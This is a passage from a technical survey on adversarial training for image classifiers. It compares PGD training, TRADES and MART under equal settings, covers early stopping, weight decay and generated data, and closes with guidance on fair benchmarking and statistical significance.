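Under AutoAttack, the network released by Rice and colleagues scored 9.38 points higher than the 2017 network. The two can be compared in steps using the networks retrained by Pang and colleagues.

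| Change | AutoAttack before | AutoAttack after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the released 2017 network to a retrained one with the same weight decay, at its best checkpoint | 44.04% | 48.72% | 4.68 |
| Weight decay raised from 0.0002 to 0.0005 | 48.72% | 52.19% | 3.47 |
| Width raised from 10 to 20 | 52.19% | 53.26% | 1.07 |
| From the retrained network to the one Rice and colleagues released | 53.26% | 53.42% | 0.16 |

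About 3.5 points of the gap are associated with weight decay and one with the wider network. The remaining 4.8 points combine the effect of early stopping with the effects of everything else that differed, such as the schedule, the number of attack steps in training (seven in 2017), the software and chance.

The gains in the table add up only because each step starts where the previous one ended, and their sizes depend on the order of the changes. Widening the network adds 1.07 points after the weight decay has been raised, but only 0.31 while it is still 0.0002. Raising the weight decay after widening then adds 4.23 points, so the two changes together give 4.54 in either order. A wide network seems to need the stronger weight decay before its extra capacity is of much use.

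Early stopping and weight decay interact in the same way. The earlier estimate, from Rice and colleagues' run with a weight decay of 0.0005, attributed about 8.2 points under PGD to early stopping and about 2.5 to all other differences, including weight decay. Starting from a weight decay of 0.0002 gives a different split. The best checkpoint at that setting had 52.1% robust accuracy under PGD-10, about five points more than the 2017 network had under a similar 20-step attack, and raising the weight decay to 0.0005 added another 4.5 points.

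The two calculations agree if a higher weight decay mainly raises the peak. Its benefit would then be about 4.5 points at the best checkpoint and no more than about 2.5 at the end of training, so a researcher needs early stopping to get most of it. For the same reason, no single percentage of the 9.4 points can be attributed to early stopping. It explains a large part, probably about half or more, but it could not have closed the gap to TRADES without the change in weight decay.

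### TRADES with the same weight decay

Rice and colleagues ran the TRADES code unchanged, so they compared PGD training at a weight decay of 0.0005 with TRADES at 0.0002. In networks retrained by Pang and colleagues, the same unequal settings gave plain PGD training 56.6% robust accuracy under PGD-10 and TRADES 54.6%. PGD training's lead of 2.0 points is almost the same as the 1.8 points Rice and colleagues measured. With a weight decay of 0.0005 for both methods, TRADES rose to about 57.4% and led by 0.8 points.

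The result is clearer under AutoAttack. The table pairs each PGD network with the TRADES network that had the same architecture, weight decay and batch normalisation mode, all at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Network | Weight decay | Mode | PGD training | TRADES | Lead of TRADES | Clean accuracy of TRADES relative to PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.0005 | train | 48.51% | 48.96% | 0.45 | −2.29 |
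| ResNet-18 | 0.0005 | eval | 48.75% | 49.06% | 0.31 | −2.03 |
| Wide ResNet, width 10 | 0.0002 | train | 48.72% | 50.94% | 2.22 | −1.64 |
| Wide ResNet, width 10 | 0.0005 | train | 52.19% | 53.83% | 1.64 | −2.03 |
| Wide ResNet, width 10 | 0.0005 | eval | 51.93% | 53.80% | 1.87 | −1.90 |
| Wide ResNet, width 20 | 0.0002 | train | 49.03% | 51.18% | 2.15 | −2.23 |
| Wide ResNet, width 20 | 0.0005 | train | 53.26% | 54.22% | 0.96 | −1.10 |
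| Wide ResNet, width 20 | 0.0005 | eval | 53.14% | 54.39% | 1.25 | −1.19 |

TRADES has higher robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy in all eight pairs. Its lead in robust accuracy is between one and a little over two points on the Wide ResNets. On the ResNet-18 it is less than half a point, which is within the noise of a single run.

Evaluating only with PGD-10 would have missed much of this gap. On the ResNet-18, the two methods are tied at 53.6% under PGD-10, and at width 20 plain PGD training is 0.2 points ahead in train mode. Attacks that only raise the ordinary loss make plain PGD training look more robust than it is, as they did in the 2020 comparison.

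Pang and colleagues trained the TRADES network of width 10 in eval mode five times with different random seeds. AutoAttack accuracy averaged 53.94% with a standard deviation of 0.10 points, so the score depends little on the seed. This average was half a point above the score of the network released by Rice and colleagues, which is twice as wide. At the time, the result put TRADES back at the top of the AutoAttack ranking among methods without extra data.

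The effect of weight decay on TRADES is less certain. Pang and colleagues put the gain in AutoAttack accuracy at about four points, but their own results at width 10 show gains of 2.0 to 2.9. Even that range may be too high, because when they retrained TRADES with its original weight decay and its original limit of 0.031, AutoAttack accuracy was 51.85%, compared with 53.08% for the network that the method's inventors released. Something besides weight decay must have made the retrained network worse. A likely cause is the timing of the learning-rate cut, which comes at epoch 75 in the original code but at epoch 100 in Pang and colleagues' default schedule. The improved TRADES scored only 1.2 points higher than the original released network.

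### The comparison by Gowal and colleagues

Gowal and colleagues ran the other large comparison of 2020 and independently reached the same conclusion. They used a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and width 10, set weight decay to 0.0005 for every method, and chose checkpoints using validation images. They included both TRADES and MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), whose loss treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones.

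The final test combined two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks with a similar one called MultiTargeted. This combination is about as strong as AutoAttack, since the network released by Rice and colleagues scored 53.38% under it and 53.42% under AutoAttack.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy with extra data | Robust accuracy with extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
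| TRADES | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
| MART | 80.51% | 51.93% | 90.45% | 58.25% |

The extra data are 500,000 unlabelled images that were given labels by another classifier. The figures for PGD training are averages over ten runs. The standard deviation of robust accuracy was 0.23 points without the extra data and 0.25 with them.

TRADES leads PGD adversarial training by 1.1 points without the extra data and by 1.0 with them. Gowal and colleagues write that this contradicts Rice and colleagues' suggestion that PGD adversarial training can match the state of the art. A poorly trained baseline does not explain the disagreement, because Gowal and colleagues also trained a network of the same size as the one Rice and colleagues had released, and it reached 52.91%, within half a point of the released one.

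If TRADES varies between runs as much as PGD training does, random variation in training gives the difference a standard error of about 0.24 points, less than a quarter of the 1.1-point lead. The choice of test images adds an error of about 0.45 points, as in the 2020 comparison, which makes the lead only about twice the combined error. On its own, a lead of that size suggests a real difference but doesn't establish one.

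The evidence for MART is weaker. Without extra data, it had the same robust accuracy as TRADES, but its clean accuracy was 4.3 points below that of PGD training. With extra data, it had no advantage in robustness. In an extreme case of gradient masking with MART, a very large network trained on the extra data had 71.08% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under the stronger attacks, so testing only with PGD would have overstated its robustness by more than 10 points.

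### How much of the lead comes from lower clean accuracy

TRADES has lower clean accuracy in both studies, so its lead in robustness might only reflect a different balance between the two. Plain PGD training has no β to adjust that balance, but training with a larger perturbation limit than the test uses should make a network more robust and less accurate on clean images.

Gowal and colleagues raised the perturbation limit during training and left it at 8/255 in the test. With a training limit of 9.6/255, plain PGD training reached 51.81% robust accuracy, 0.1 points below TRADES, and 83.60% clean accuracy, 0.9 points above TRADES. At 8.8/255, the figures were 51.65% and 82.13%. Raising the training limit did not improve TRADES in a similar way, perhaps because β had already set the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

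Raising the training limit alone removed nine tenths of TRADES's lead on this network. These are individual results, and the baseline's clean accuracy varied by more than a point between runs, so the 0.9-point difference is weak evidence. With extra data, the larger limit closed only about a third of the gap, leaving TRADES 0.7 points ahead. Even so, the experiment shows that comparing methods at a single training limit can make a shift in the balance between clean and robust accuracy look like a better method.

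TRADES changes both the loss that training minimises and the loss that the training attack maximises. In another experiment, Gowal and colleagues separated these changes by training all four combinations without extra data.

| Loss minimised in training | Loss raised by the training attack | Clean accuracy | 40-step PGD | Stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | Ordinary loss | 84.85% | 53.87% | 50.80% |
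| PGD training | KL divergence | 88.21% | 50.67% | 48.53% |
| TRADES | Ordinary loss | 83.01% | 54.19% | 52.76% |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 82.74% | 53.85% | 51.91% |

The gain comes from the loss that TRADES minimises. The KL attack that TRADES uses made the network slightly less robust than an ordinary attack did. When both methods used the ordinary attack, the TRADES loss raised robust accuracy by two points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points. With extra data, however, TRADES did half a point better with the KL attack than with the ordinary one.

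Again, the difference does not show up under a weaker test. Under the 40-step PGD attack in the table, PGD training scores 53.87% and standard TRADES scores 53.85%.

### Re-runs from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers have repeated the comparison because they needed baselines for new methods. In *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 networks on three data sets, using the same schedule and weight decay for all methods. They report results for both the last checkpoint and the one with the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD. The table shows how many percentage points TRADES and MART were ahead of plain PGD training under AutoAttack.

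| Data set | TRADES, last checkpoint | TRADES, best checkpoint | MART, last checkpoint | MART, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| SVHN | 6.2 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

This is the cleanest available comparison of the gap with and without early stopping, because each method's columns differ only in the checkpoint. On CIFAR-10, early stopping removes two thirds of TRADES's lead over plain PGD training. Plain PGD training loses five points of AutoAttack accuracy between its best and last checkpoints, while TRADES loses only 1.2, so much of TRADES's apparent advantage at the end of training comes from losing robustness more slowly.

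Early stopping removes the whole lead on CIFAR-100 but less than half of it on SVHN. The SVHN result is hard to interpret because *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* had found TRADES more than six points behind on that data set under the same attack.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 100-epoch runs with a weight decay of 0.0005 for every method. The next table lists them with the other CIFAR-10 results. All scores were measured with AutoAttack, except those of Gowal and colleagues, who used their own equally strong test.

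| Re-run | Network | PGD training | TRADES | MART | Lead of TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 48.5% | 49.0% | – | 0.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, best checkpoint | ResNet-18 | 46.3% | 48.0% | 47.5% | 1.7 |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 44.3% | 47.0% | 45.9% | 2.7 |
| Pang and colleagues | Wide ResNet, 34 layers | 52.2% | 53.8% | – | 1.6 |
| Gowal and colleagues | Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 50.8% | 51.9% | 51.9% | 1.1 |
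| Liu and colleagues | Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 47.8% | 50.4% | 49.6% | 2.6 |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | Wide ResNet, 34 layers | 48.2% | 49.3% | 48.5% | 1.2 |

TRADES beats PGD training in every row, but on the ResNet-18 its lead grows as the baseline gets weaker. From the top row to the third, PGD training loses 4.2 points and TRADES loses two. Some of this is arithmetic, since a baseline that scores low by chance widens the lead, but ordinary variation between runs is far too small to produce a four-point drop. PGD training seems to lose more than TRADES from unsuitable settings or a late checkpoint.

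The Wide ResNet results of Gonçalves and colleagues suggest the same thing. They used the same weight decay, batch size and starting learning rate as Pang and colleagues, yet their PGD network is four points less robust under AutoAttack. A checkpoint from well after the peak would produce such a shortfall, but their training schedule also differs, with learning-rate cuts at epochs 75 and 90. Whatever the cause, the PGD baselines in papers from 2025 and 2026 can be considerably weaker than what researchers achieved with the same method in 2020.

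TRADES had lower clean accuracy in all of these CIFAR-10 re-runs. The difference was just over one point in both comparisons by Gonçalves and colleagues, and 4.7 points for the Wide ResNet of Liu and colleagues, where the lead in robustness was also among the largest.

Outside CIFAR-10, the ranking varies by dataset and by study. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, Gonçalves and colleagues found TRADES less robust than plain PGD training under AutoAttack, by 1.6 points on the ResNet-18 and 0.6 on the Wide ResNet. MART was half a point ahead of plain PGD training on both. On CIFAR-100 they found TRADES 1.8 points ahead on both networks, where Liu and colleagues had found a tie at the best checkpoint.

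### The size of the advantage

On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, TRADES is an estimated one to two points more robust than early-stopped PGD training on Wide ResNets. On a ResNet-18 with a well-trained baseline, the advantage is half a point or less. Larger leads come from comparisons in which the baseline scored well below what others had achieved with it. TRADES usually has clean accuracy one to two points lower, and PGD training with a larger perturbation limit can close much of the robustness gap.

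It is fairly certain that TRADES has some advantage under these conditions, since several teams with different code have found one. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because they all tested on the same 10,000 images. If the advantage happens to be a few tenths of a point larger on those images than on images in general, every team's result has the same error.

Gradient masking is unlikely to have created the lead. Li and colleagues found it in only one of ten CIFAR-100 runs of TRADES at β = 6 with batches of 128 images, and AutoAttack would have made a masked network look worse. The stronger test used by Gowal and colleagues lacks AutoAttack's gradient-free attack, but their largest TRADES network scored 57.14% under that test and 57.20% under AutoAttack, so it showed no sign of masking.

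The settings are a greater source of doubt. Giving two methods the same weight decay and schedule is fairer than using the values from each method's own code, but the shared values may still suit one method better. Pang and colleagues started from the settings of Rice and colleagues, which suited PGD training, and TRADES still did better. None of these studies tuned the weight decay, schedule, training limit and β equally thoroughly for each method, and doing so could change a difference as small as one point.

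## Which approaches still improved on early stopping

Under equal settings, TRADES beats early-stopped PGD training by only one or two points, while PGD training loses eight points after its peak. Preventing that drop might therefore help more than a new loss function. Rice and colleagues tested five standard remedies for overfitting, and only extra training images clearly improved on early stopping. Later work showed that with enough extra images, early stopping is hardly needed.

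### Penalties and altered training images

All five tests used CIFAR-10, a pre-activation ResNet-18 and PGD-10 training:

- An L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, which drives many weights to zero.
- An L2 penalty uses the squares of the weights instead. This is ordinary weight decay, at strengths above the usual 0.0005.
- Cutout blanks out a square patch of each training image.
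- Mixup trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion.
- Semi-supervised training adds unlabelled images, which an ordinary classifier labels first.

In the table, "best" and "final" mean the same as before, except that the "final" figures for early stopping come from the checkpoint chosen on validation images.

| Remedy | Robust accuracy, final | Robust accuracy, best | Clean accuracy, final | Clean accuracy, best |
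|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.1% | 53.3% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| L1 penalty | 47.0% | 51.4% | 84.1% | 84.6% |
| L2 penalty | 44.8% or 48.6% | 53.6% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Cutout | 51.2% | 53.3% | 83.2% | 83.6% |
| Mixup | 50.9% | 53.7% | 76.7% | 81.0% |
| Semi-supervised data | 52.9% | 59.8% | 77.0% | 82.8% |

No remedy trained to the end beat early stopping. The comparison gave the remedies an advantage, because Rice and colleagues tried several penalty strengths, cutout patch sizes and mixup blending settings, and reported the best setting for each.

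The L2 penalty has two final figures because the main table in Rice and colleagues' paper implies 44.8% and a more detailed table in the appendix implies 48.6%. The version they published in July 2020 repeats the 44.8% but does not resolve the discrepancy. The appendix also lists a fall of 8.8 points from the best checkpoint, which fits only 44.8%. However, they call L2 the better of the two penalties, and its final score beats the L1 penalty's 47.0% only if the figure is 48.6%. Both figures are well below 53.1%.

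Weak penalties did not prevent robust overfitting, and strong ones prevented it only by making the network fit the training images so poorly that its accuracy on them was no higher than on the test images. With cutout, robust accuracy declined at every patch size, though more slowly with larger patches. The best patch was 14 pixels wide, which covers about a fifth of the image.

Mixup came closer to solving the problem. Robust test accuracy was very noisy but rose throughout training, though it still ended about two points below the early-stopped network's.

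The "best" column shows the results of combining each remedy with early stopping. The L2 penalty and mixup beat early stopping alone by 0.3 and 0.4 points, which is within sampling error. Cutout makes no difference, and the L1 penalty is about two points worse. The L2 penalty's best checkpoint has 3.3 points more clean accuracy than the early-stopped network at about the same robustness. That would be a useful improvement, but it comes from a single run, and Rice and colleagues do not discuss it.

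### Extra unlabelled images

Only adding semi-supervised data improved on early stopping. Half of each training batch came from CIFAR-10 and half from 500,000 images in Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures from the web. The best checkpoint had 59.8% robust accuracy, 6.5 points more than the best checkpoint without the extra images. Early stopping was still necessary because robust accuracy swung widely between epochs, which pulled the final average down to 52.9%.

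The extra images also improved robustness more than a larger network did. The Wide ResNet trained without them peaked at 56.8%, 3.0 points below the ResNet-18 trained with them. Using both helped further, since Carmon and colleagues had reached 61.5% that way.

Gowal and colleagues measured a similar gain from extra data, 7.6 points, for plain PGD training. Their run with extra data processed about 20 million images, counting repeats, compared with 10 million for the run without it. The additional computation is unlikely to explain the gain, because training longer on CIFAR-10 alone leads to overfitting.

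Extra data raises the peak in robust test accuracy, while early stopping can only recover it. In PGD training on CIFAR-10 alone, robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising after this peak, but robust accuracy on the test images falls. Early stopping keeps a checkpoint from before the gap between the two has grown large. With more images, the network has more to learn before it can start memorising, so the gap grows less and the peak is higher.

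### Generated images and the fading need for early stopping

Suitable unlabelled images are not always available, so researchers began to generate them. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. For CIFAR-10, they used a model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images. They specified the class of each image to be generated, and that class served as its label.

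They trained a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and width 10 using TRADES, and averaged the weights during training. Each epoch had 50,000 images regardless of how many they had generated, so adding images did not lengthen training. In the main series of runs, 15,000 of these were real and 35,000 generated. The next table shows accuracy under AutoAttack after 400 epochs. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest robust accuracy under PGD-40 on validation images.

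| Generated images | Epoch of best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, last checkpoint | Gain from early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.4% | 45.3% | 9.1 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.7% | 48.9% | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.9% | 53.4% | 5.4 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.9% | 59.1% | 0.8 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.8% | 62.8% | 0.0 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.4% | 63.5% | −0.2 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.5% | 64.5% | 0.0 |

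As the number of generated images grows, robust accuracy peaks closer to the end of training and the gain from early stopping disappears. The network trained without generated images followed the same learning-rate schedule and peaked at epoch 91, so the schedule can't explain the later peak. As Wang and colleagues added images, robust accuracy fell on the training images and rose on the test images, which narrowed the gap between them.

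Repetition probably explains much of this. Over 400 epochs, the network trains on each generated image about 70 times if there are 200,000 of them, and 28 times if there are 500,000. It still trains on each real image about 120 times, more than the network without generated images had when it peaked. Repeating the real images therefore does little harm if most of each batch consists of images that are repeated less often.

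Adding a million generated images improved the last checkpoint by 18.2 points but the best checkpoint by only 9.0. Comparing last checkpoints therefore overstates the benefit of the images, since early stopping alone would have provided about half of the gain.

Wang and colleagues also tested longer training, with larger batches and a higher share of generated images. Without generated images, the best checkpoint of a 400-epoch run came at epoch 86, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 54.6% there to 44.9% by the end. An 800-epoch run had a lower best score, 53.1%. With 20 million generated images, the best checkpoint of a 400-epoch run came at epoch 370 and scored 63.7%, while the last scored 63.8%. Extending training to 2,400 epochs raised both scores to 67.3%, so longer training helped, as it does in ordinary image classification.

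These runs used TRADES, so they do not directly show that early stopping becomes unnecessary in plain PGD training. The semi-supervised run by Rice and colleagues did use plain PGD training and showed no severe overfitting, which suggests that much the same happens there. Wang and colleagues kept early stopping as a default because it adds little overhead and does no harm.

The quality of the generated images matters too. A common measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated and real images are more alike. Training on a million images made with five generation steps (FID 35.5) gave 57.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, and using 20 steps (FID 1.8) raised it to 63.4%. Even the lower-quality images gave better results than no generated images. With generated data, cutout and four other augmentation methods all scored slightly lower than the usual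 random crops and flips.

On Tiny ImageNet, most of the benefit depended on outside data. Images from a generator trained only on the Tiny ImageNet training set raised robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%. Images from one trained on the full ImageNet, which is much larger, raised it to 31.3%. Generated images can therefore bring in information from a larger data set, so comparisons need to account for the generator's training data.

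### CIFAR-10 robust accuracy in 2026

In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the L-infinity limit of 8/255 was 73.71%. The early-stopped baseline reached 53.42% and ranked 65th of 98 robust networks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) trained the leading network on 300 million generated images.

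The table traces the rise through networks for which the size and the number of added images are known.

| Network | Added images | Number of weights | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stopped baseline | None | 186 million | 53.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, 400 epochs | None | 36 million | 54.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, 400 epochs | 1 million | 36 million | 63.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2,400 epochs | 20 million | 36 million | 67.3% |
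| Wang and colleagues, 2,000 epochs | 50 million | 267 million | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | Over 316 million | 73.7% |

The first million generated images added nine points. This was the largest step in the table and the only one in which nothing else changed. More images and longer training then added four points to the same network. The last two steps combined larger networks with more images and added about three points each.

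Network size seems to matter less than the amount of data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation as Wang and colleagues' largest network to train a network with less than a third as many weights on more images, and it scored 0.9 points higher. A pre-activation ResNet-18 trained on 100 million generated images scores 58.50% on the leaderboard, higher than any network trained on CIFAR-10 alone, regardless of size.

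The best network trained without outside or generated images reaches 58.09% robust accuracy. It has the same architecture as the early-stopped baseline and uses the same data, so its 4.7-point gain comes from better training methods. This gain is a little under a quarter of the 20.3-point rise since 2020. The rest came with more images and larger networks, but this split is approximate because the leading networks also use better training methods.

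Even without extra data, the largest gains over early stopping exceed those from TRADES. Adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training, reaches 56.17% robust accuracy on a Wide ResNet of width 10. On the same architecture, Pang and colleagues measured about 52% for plain PGD training and 54% for TRADES. Gowal and colleagues found that, without extra data, averaging the weights over the course of training improved robustness by as much as TRADES did.

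Adding training images made a similar difference on CIFAR-100. The top network on its RobustBench leaderboard, trained on 50 million generated images, scores 42.7%, while the best network trained without added images scores 32.5%.

Extra data also raised clean accuracy, whereas TRADES usually lowers it. The leading CIFAR-10 network has 93.7% clean accuracy, compared with 85.3% for the early-stopped baseline. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the networks on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers, the best of which scores 99.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images. The ten most robust networks averaged 5.9 points below that.

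Bunzel names a different network as the most robust, with 75.28% under AutoAttack. It adds a component to the leading network that simplifies its internal signals. An attack adapted to that component reduced the score to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's, so RobustBench ranks it second. Croce and colleagues also keep networks off the leaderboard if their output for the same image can vary or if they run an optimisation for each image, because such defences often just make gradient-based attacks harder.

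All 98 networks date from 2018 to 2024, according to Bunzel, so the top score has stood for about two years. Bartoldson and colleagues' results suggest why it is hard to beat. They trained hundreds of networks and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow, but E remains. In the full version, B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images. Even with perfect images, the formula implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, close to a billion times as many as the leading network needed.

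The remaining 10% may be impossible for anyone to classify correctly. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the leading network got wrong. They judged 727 of them invalid, because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or produced what looked like a different one. Average human accuracy would be 90.5% if people classified the rest of the test set correctly. This estimate comes from only three people on the same team, and the 90% limit is an extrapolation far beyond any network yet trained, but the two figures agree closely.

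New methods that do not add data continue to appear, but their scores are much lower. Gonçalves and colleagues tested several components that can be added to an existing network, including their own, which raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under a combination of standard attacks by 5.0 points over plain PGD training. However, their PGD baseline was weak, which may account for much of that gain. FTA2C, a rival component from 2026, reached 48.1% accuracy under AutoAttack on a Wide ResNet of width 10. Pang and colleagues had already scored four points higher on that architecture with early-stopped PGD training alone.

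## What a fair comparison of robust training methods requires

TRADES's real advantage over early-stopped PGD training is only one or two percentage points, so a single unfair choice of checkpoint, settings, data or attack can hide or reverse it.

### Seven steps and the errors they prevent

1. Give both methods the same data, network and threat model, and the same extras, such as weight averaging. Otherwise the new loss gets the credit for a larger network or for more images.
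2. Tune the baseline as thoroughly as the new method. Changing the weight decay alone moved PGD training by almost six points under AutoAttack.
3. Choose every method's checkpoint by the same rule, on images held out of both the training set and the test set. This prevents a comparison between one network at its peak and another well past it.
4. Report the last checkpoint as well as the best one. Readers can then distinguish a method that reaches a higher peak from one that declines more slowly.
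5. Test the chosen checkpoints with AutoAttack or something stronger, and add an attack designed against the new method if it does anything unusual. A weaker test can mistake gradient masking for robustness.
6. Train each method with several random seeds, and report the mean and the spread. A single run may be lucky, and it can hide a method that sometimes collapses.
7. Report clean accuracy beside robust accuracy. Without it, a method that merely gives up one for the other looks like an improvement.

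The researcher does not use the test images until step 5. Returning to step 2 after seeing the test results would turn the test set into a validation set.

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (*Does simple trump complex?*, 2025) show how much can depend on step 5. They tested which parts of DyART, a complicated method, make networks robust. DyART tries to enlarge the margin, the distance from an image to the decision boundary. They started from a simpler margin method and added DyART's components one at a time, always on the same type of network. They left out the weight averaging and the ten million generated images that the original DyART experiments used, because the effect of either could have been mistaken for an effect of the loss. They chose checkpoints by accuracy on 1,024 attacked validation images.

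The simple method with two of the added components had 49.3% robust accuracy under APGD on the cross-entropy loss, while DyART had 33.5%. Under AutoAttack, DyART had 33.2% and the simple method had 0.13%. A comparison using only APGD would have wrongly put the simple method almost 16 points ahead. The search for good settings probably made this worse, because Brooks and colleagues chose settings by validation accuracy under APGD, which favors a network that resists that attack, whether or not it resists others.

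Zhao and colleagues trained all the methods they compared under the same settings, and their results show a milder reversal. At the best checkpoint, their own single-step method has 60.4% robust accuracy under PGD-10, about five points more than FGSM-PGI, an older method that starts each attack from information saved in earlier ones. Under AutoAttack, their method has 48.1%, half a point less than FGSM-PGI.

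### The FastAT Benchmark

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) applied most of these steps to fast adversarial training, which replaces the many attack steps of PGD training with one or a few. Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty methods in a single codebase and banned outside and generated images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained a ResNet-18 with each method for 100 epochs, using a weight decay of 0.0005 and a batch size of 128. They set aside 1,000 training images for validation, kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on those images, and repeated each run with three seeds.

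The table gives mean CIFAR-10 results for the two versions of PGD training and six of the fast methods. NuAT penalises predictions that vary around an image, and LIET removes information about the label from the attack's starting point.

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, no averaging | 85.35% | 48.35% | 44.33% | 1 h 56 min |
| PGD training, weight averaging | 82.36% | 55.05% | 50.49% | 1 h 57 min |
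| NuAT | 80.98% | 55.33% | 50.10% | 49 min |
| LIET | 80.68% | 56.69% | 49.99% | 43 min |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 56.43% | 49.89% | 44 min |
| GAT | 85.10% | 54.91% | 49.15% | 48 min |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 53.99% | 48.64% | 30 min |
| SSAT | 84.80% | 52.40% | 38.33% | 35 min |

Pan and Yao write in their abstract that good single-step methods "can match or surpass PGD-AT robustness" with much less computation. Whether this is true depends on which version of PGD training is used as the baseline. Under AutoAttack, 14 of the 19 fast methods beat the version without averaging by at least a point, and the best leads it by more than five, but none beats the version with averaging.

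Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, θ̄, and moves it slightly after every update:

θ̄ ← 0.9995 · θ̄ + 0.0005 · θ

The copy is roughly an average over the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs here. Pan and Yao state that they applied averaging to every method, along with label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct class below 100%. Yet they list PGD training both with and without averaging, and don't explain why they include the version without it. If the fast methods all use averaging, as their statement implies, then comparing them with PGD without averaging, the comparison that favours them most, breaks step 1.

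The version without averaging is also weak, scoring four points below a similar model from 2020. Pang and colleagues trained that model, a ResNet-18, using early-stopped PGD training with the same weight decay and no averaging, and it reached 48.5% robust accuracy. The learning-rate schedule, a single smooth cycle over the whole run, may be one cause of the gap, since Rice and colleagues had found that smoother schedules lower peak robust accuracy.

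The other two data sets give much the same picture. LIET is the most robust fast method on both.

| Data set | Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | PGD training, no averaging | 59.11% | 21.44% | 1 h 52 min |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD training, weight averaging | 57.62% | 26.90% | 1 h 57 min |
| CIFAR-100 | LIET | 50.47% | 26.64% | 39 min |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD training, no averaging | 51.37% | 17.04% | 7 h 56 min |
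| Tiny ImageNet | PGD training, weight averaging | 48.07% | 19.77% | 7 h 56 min |
| Tiny ImageNet | LIET | 44.80% | 19.88% | 3 h 11 min |

LIET's lead of 0.1 points on Tiny ImageNet is smaller than the variation between seeds, so the result is a tie. Its clean accuracy is lower than that of averaged PGD training on all three data sets, by 1.7, 7.2 and 3.3 points. The best single-step methods therefore come close to the robustness of this stronger baseline but lose some clean accuracy. GAT differs on CIFAR-10, where its clean accuracy is 2.7 points higher than that of averaged PGD training and its robustness is 1.3 points lower.

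The most robust fast methods save time whichever baseline one chooses. They train in a third to two fifths of the time that PGD training needs, and FGSM-RS-CS needs about a quarter of it on CIFAR-10. Saving time can require more memory, however. On Tiny ImageNet, FGSM-PGI used 18.6 gigabytes of graphics memory at its peak, compared with 4.6 for PGD training. GradAlign, nominally a fast method, took ten hours there, two hours longer than PGD training, and was less robust than the averaged version.

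A fair speed comparison can also give each method the same training time instead of the same number of epochs. In 45 minutes, averaged PGD training could run for about 40 epochs with the learning-rate schedule shortened to fit, but the benchmark has no such run. It also reports only the selected checkpoint, so it omits step 4.

Repeating the runs did reveal a problem with ELLE, a method that encourages the loss to change linearly around each image. Its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs near 47% and a third near 3% would give those figures. If that is what happened, the collapsed run still had about 47% robust accuracy under PGD-10, which would explain why selection by PGD-10 did not reject it. A researcher who trained ELLE only once would probably have missed the failure, and one who tested it only with PGD-10 would have missed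 it even with three seeds.

### How much evidence a one-point lead provides

Suppose two networks have 50% and 51% robust accuracy on the same 10,000 test images, and for 2,000 of those images, only one of the two networks is right. The standard error of the difference is 0.45 points, by the same calculation as for neighbouring checkpoints, so the one-point lead is 2.2 standard errors. If the two networks were equally robust, chance would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about once in 40 comparisons.

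The answer depends heavily on the number of disagreements:

| Images on which the networks disagree | Standard error of the difference | Lead in standard errors | How often chance produces such a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 points | 3.2 | About 1 in 600 |
| 2,000 | 0.45 points | 2.2 | About 1 in 40 |
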